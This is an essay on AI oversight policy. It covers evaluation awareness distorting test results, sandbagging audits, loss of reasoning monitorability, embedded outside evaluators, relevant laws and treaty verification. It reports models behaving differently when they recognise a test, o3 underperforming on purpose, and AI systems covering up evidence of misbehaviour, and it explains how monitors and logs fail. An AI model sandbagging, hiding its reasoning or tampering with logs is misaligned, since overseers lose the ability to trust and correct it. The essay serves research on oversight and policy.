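Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 7.9%. The model appears about a fifth safer, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. Testers can't easily correct for this, because they know only how often the model mentions being tested, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

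By early 2026, this problem had begun to prevent testers from reaching a conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo tested an early version of the model and saw no significant signs of serious misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR judged the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 to be low but raised a similar concern about evaluation awareness, according to a summary by PulseAugur.

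These findings mostly concern propensity. For a capability threshold, awareness matters only if it also leads the model to do worse, and testers can partly correct for that. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 study by AISI and others, one team trained five models, some of them to underperform deliberately, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. The most effective method was to train a model briefly on a correct demonstration of the task, which often restored its full performance. However, this also improved the scores of models that had not been underperforming deliberately, so it didn't identify the ones that had.

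That limitation is less serious for a cutoff, because the threshold applies to what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score. Testers could train every model this way and use the higher of the two scores. But this requires access to the weights or a training service, as well as a correct demonstration, which may not exist for a task beyond human ability. The study also used models that people had trained to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might respond differently.

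### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Another way to check for sandbagging is to read the model's reasoning, though this works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

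Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's approach has been to reward models for the results of their reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. He gives three reasons why this is becoming less effective:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the line between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning.
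- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

The last of these connects monitorability to perplexity, the pretraining measure that Pachocki later proposed for limits on development. As perplexity falls, a model can do more without writing anything a monitor could read. Monitors that work on today's models may therefore fail on later ones, even if nobody changes how the models reason.

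GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that the model performs better than earlier ones but is harder to monitor. OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did, and that this wasn't intentional. The Information reported that a new technique for boosting performance might have made the model's reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, told Axios that the lack of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

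Pachocki also says that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims may well be true, but the loss of monitorability weakens the evidence for better alignment. He doesn't consider the problem insurmountable, and hopes to monitor both a model's written reasoning and its internal activity.

Monitors also depend on accurate records of what an agent did. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as other security-critical systems. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who relies on a developer's logs should therefore test the logging system first.

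### Reasons to keep the reading low

A threshold that halts development can cost a company billions of pounds, so the company has a reason to want a low score. It can get one without falsifying anything. Suppose it tests ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 7, and the test has a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 6.2. If the company reports only that score, its report is accurate, but the threshold has in effect risen by about 0.8.

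The laboratory could also test before it has built its best tools, or stop improving the test setup once the model passes. If engineers keep retraining a model until it scores below the threshold, they can't tell from the score whether it lacks the ability or has it and does badly on that particular test.

METR has acknowledged that requiring companies to share what they learn about risks may encourage them not to look, according to PulseAugur. A duty to disclose therefore works best alongside a duty to test. The rule could specify the model version, tools and computing budget in advance, require the developer to log every run, and treat a missing result as if the model had crossed the threshold.

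A model may also have a reason to score low if a restriction would interfere with its goals. In the chemistry scenario, o3 underperformed only after reading that a high score would affect its deployment. Hiding a test's consequences from the model is a weak defence, because developers publish their frameworks and future models will probably learn about them in training. It would help more to give the early stages mild consequences, such as a closer review, so that neither the company nor the model gains much from a low score.

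Companies can also make honest mistakes. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that the company had not noticed at the time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. The company then revised an earlier risk rating. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less sure because its best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. An outsider might have found the classifier gap sooner.

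### What an outside evaluator has to see

Testing a public model through its ordinary interface reveals little about a developer's most advanced system or how its staff use it. METR had the fullest access so far during its 11-week study of research acceleration at Anthropic. thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it received.

| Evidence | What it could show | What METR received |
|---|---|---|
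| Unreleased models | Whether the strongest system has passed a threshold | Benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers |
| Internal usage logs | How much of the research AI does, and with how much freedom | Spending on agents over time, code volumes and documents on autonomous research |
| Computing records | Whether progress came from more chips, and whether anyone ran an undeclared training run | Training compute in many areas of work |
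| Staff interviews | Whether staff follow the written policy | About 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics |

Anthropic also gave METR data on who had contributed to which advances. In a few cases, it withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

The public received far less, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. METR could disclose only how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic's McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, ETV Bharat reports.

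This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but not against showing the full report to a government body. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence. A less confrontational option would be to give a second evaluator the unredacted report and let it state publicly whether it agrees.

METR has had to work within similar limits in other reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, but it still had to take many of the company's answers on trust. It also doubted that its methods would stand up to a developer determined to game the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside four companies. Any participant could withdraw partway through for any reason, so a company that expected bad results could leave. Participants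 could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it seemed highly relevant to the conclusions about risk.

Even so, reviewers have disagreed with developers. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR examined non-public material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. But the disagreement had no automatic consequence. A threshold binds a company only if the evaluator's conclusion triggers the restriction, or at least shifts the burden of proof to the developer.

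### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement: outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents, check whether staff follow the company's stated practices, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

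Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. McCandlish describes the acceleration study as a separate project that began well before this programme.

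Anthropic's evaluators fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including the biosecurity group SecureBio | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Highest, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the middle tier |

METR's terms are much better than the acceleration study's. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open during the talks.

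The exclusion of model architecture may matter. The dispute over Astra concerned whether a new technique had made its reasoning less transparent, and an evaluator who can't see how a model works might be unable to settle a dispute like that. thezvi argues more generally that the promise of employee-like access hasn't fully held up in practice, because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

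Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and presumably could end the arrangement. Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. A company that chooses its own evaluator can still leave doubts about independence, even if it satisfies the other conditions.

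METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on any developer for money, but it might hesitate to publish something that would end its access. This pressure would largely disappear if a regulator assigned evaluators to companies and set the terms. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations (METR, 2025). A regulator could use it as a starting point.

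Government testers have some advantages over private groups. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI have had access to its systems at several stages of development, and they have expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence that companies lack. These arrangements are also voluntary, so the company decides what to show them and when.

### What the law requires

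Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Several binding laws address some of the same matters, but they differ in how they treat models that a company uses only internally.

| Arrangement | Force | Outside checks | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
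| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor for each company | No separate duty in the reported terms |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Binding Act; voluntary code as a way to comply | European Commission can demand documents and test models | Mostly outside the Act |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding | Reports to the state, but no compulsory outside audit | Included |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Reports to a state office | Largely as in California |

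The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to test the models, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a cutoff. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In many cases, the code calls for independent evaluation.

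The EU AI Act mainly applies to models that a developer puts on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used for purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory might argue that this exclusion covers a model that only helps its researchers. Officials could reply that such a model is essential to the products it helps create, but nobody seems to have tested either argument.

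California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. New York's law largely follows California's. Neither law requires independent audits of whether developers do what they promised, but Illinois lawmakers have taken up the idea.

The most capable systems may spend months inside a company before release. Three of the unreleased models on which METR based its findings finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A rule that applied only at release would not yet have required a check on any of them, although Anthropic's staff were already using the company's best internal model for research. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according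 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

California's law also relies on companies to write clear promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

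The scores measure what companies promised in 2025, not how they behaved. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. An auditor can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. The fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the heaviest duties.

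Companies may also separate their legal documents from their working policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework still defines its own approach to the most serious risks. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping them separate makes sense because a company can revise its own policy faster than legislators can revise a law, but regulators may then be checking the less demanding document. thezvi makes this complaint about Anthropic, which wrote a separate framework for California, and suspects that an unwilling company could game any required risk report without much difficulty.

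Pachocki wants to turn company policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Outside enforcement would answer the complaint that OpenAI certifies its own compliance.

### What a rival government could check

A foreign government has to look for physical or financial traces, because it can't rely on a developer's cooperation or on auditors another country appointed. The three main indicators differ greatly in how many traces they leave.

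Infrastructure dependence on AI leaves the most evidence, because many organisations are involved. Contracts, bills and supplier registers record which organisations use which AI systems, and an inspector can visit a waterworks and ask staff to run it without the AI. A country might keep these records secret, but the information exists outside the AI developer.

External actuation leaves traces on the systems an agent acts on, as it did on Hugging Face's network. Banks, cloud companies and network operators can also record what agents do on their systems. But this evidence exists only after an agent has acted, so it cannot reveal an ability that no agent has used outside the laboratory.

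Self-improvement is the hardest to verify, although one part of it is easy to see. Large training runs need many chips in constant use. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's definition begins, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100. The work then takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

which is about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines for a site of that size, and export records give some idea of where the chips went.

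None of this shows what the chips are doing. A site that draws 45 megawatts might be training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. The signal will also shrink as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as assumed earlier, 5 megawatts would be enough two years later, and that is much easier to overlook. A developer might also spread the work across several sites.

Running AI research agents takes little computing power. If each chip can serve ten agents, a laboratory running 10,000 of them needs 1,000 chips and about 1.4 megawatts, a tiny part of a large data centre that already runs the same models for customers. The experiments the agents design need far more computing power, but so do experiments designed by people, so a laboratory where AI leads 80% of the research looks much the same from outside as one where it leads 20%.

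Researchers have proposed ways to inspect data centres without exposing all their secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification for rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features built into the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If a country defeats one layer, another may still detect the violation. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

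Inspectors could use such devices to check a random sample of declared work. If 1% of a developer's declarations were false, and inspectors could repeat any job on computers they trust and compare the results, checking 300 random jobs would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration. This depends on the devices recording every job, because a sample of declared work can't include jobs run in a hidden data centre.

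Sampling also confirms only what a chip computed. An agent that writes a program to sort data does the same computation whether the program will help a customer or train the next model. Because automated research is defined by its purpose, inspectors would need to read the agents' instructions and results to identify it. Those are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets, and McCandlish's worry about handing others a roadmap is stronger when the reader is a rival state.

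The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, rather than the warheads inside the missiles. A first agreement on AI would probably take the same approach and limit chips, data centres or large training runs. Such limits would slow self-improvement only indirectly, but a rival could check them, which is why the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence relies on locating AI chips.

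Verifying a shared threshold on research automation would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as reports from staff interviews, whistleblowers and evaluators whom both sides accept. That might be enough to catch a large, long-running violation involving thousands of employees. It would be less useful against a small group of people running many AI agents, and automation moves research toward such groups. This is a strong reason to agree on inspections early, while AI research still needs many people who could report a violation.

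In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology now. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI research would outweigh the drawbacks, but they argue that without preparation, their preferred approach would be impossible to carry out later. Their argument is persuasive because the technology takes years to develop, would be useful for many different agreements, and would cost a government only the research budget if it decided against a slowdown.

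Diplomacy is at an even earlier stage. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two sides planned another exchange by November, but they seem to have announced no shared thresholds or inspections. Amodei welcomed the incident channel as a step towards cooperation.

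The channel could still help with verification if each side used it to report escapes that the other could confirm from its own networks. A government that had received several accurate reports would have some reason to believe the next one. But progress may be slow. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and it took them another 24 years to sign the INF Treaty, which let each side inspect the other's missile sites.
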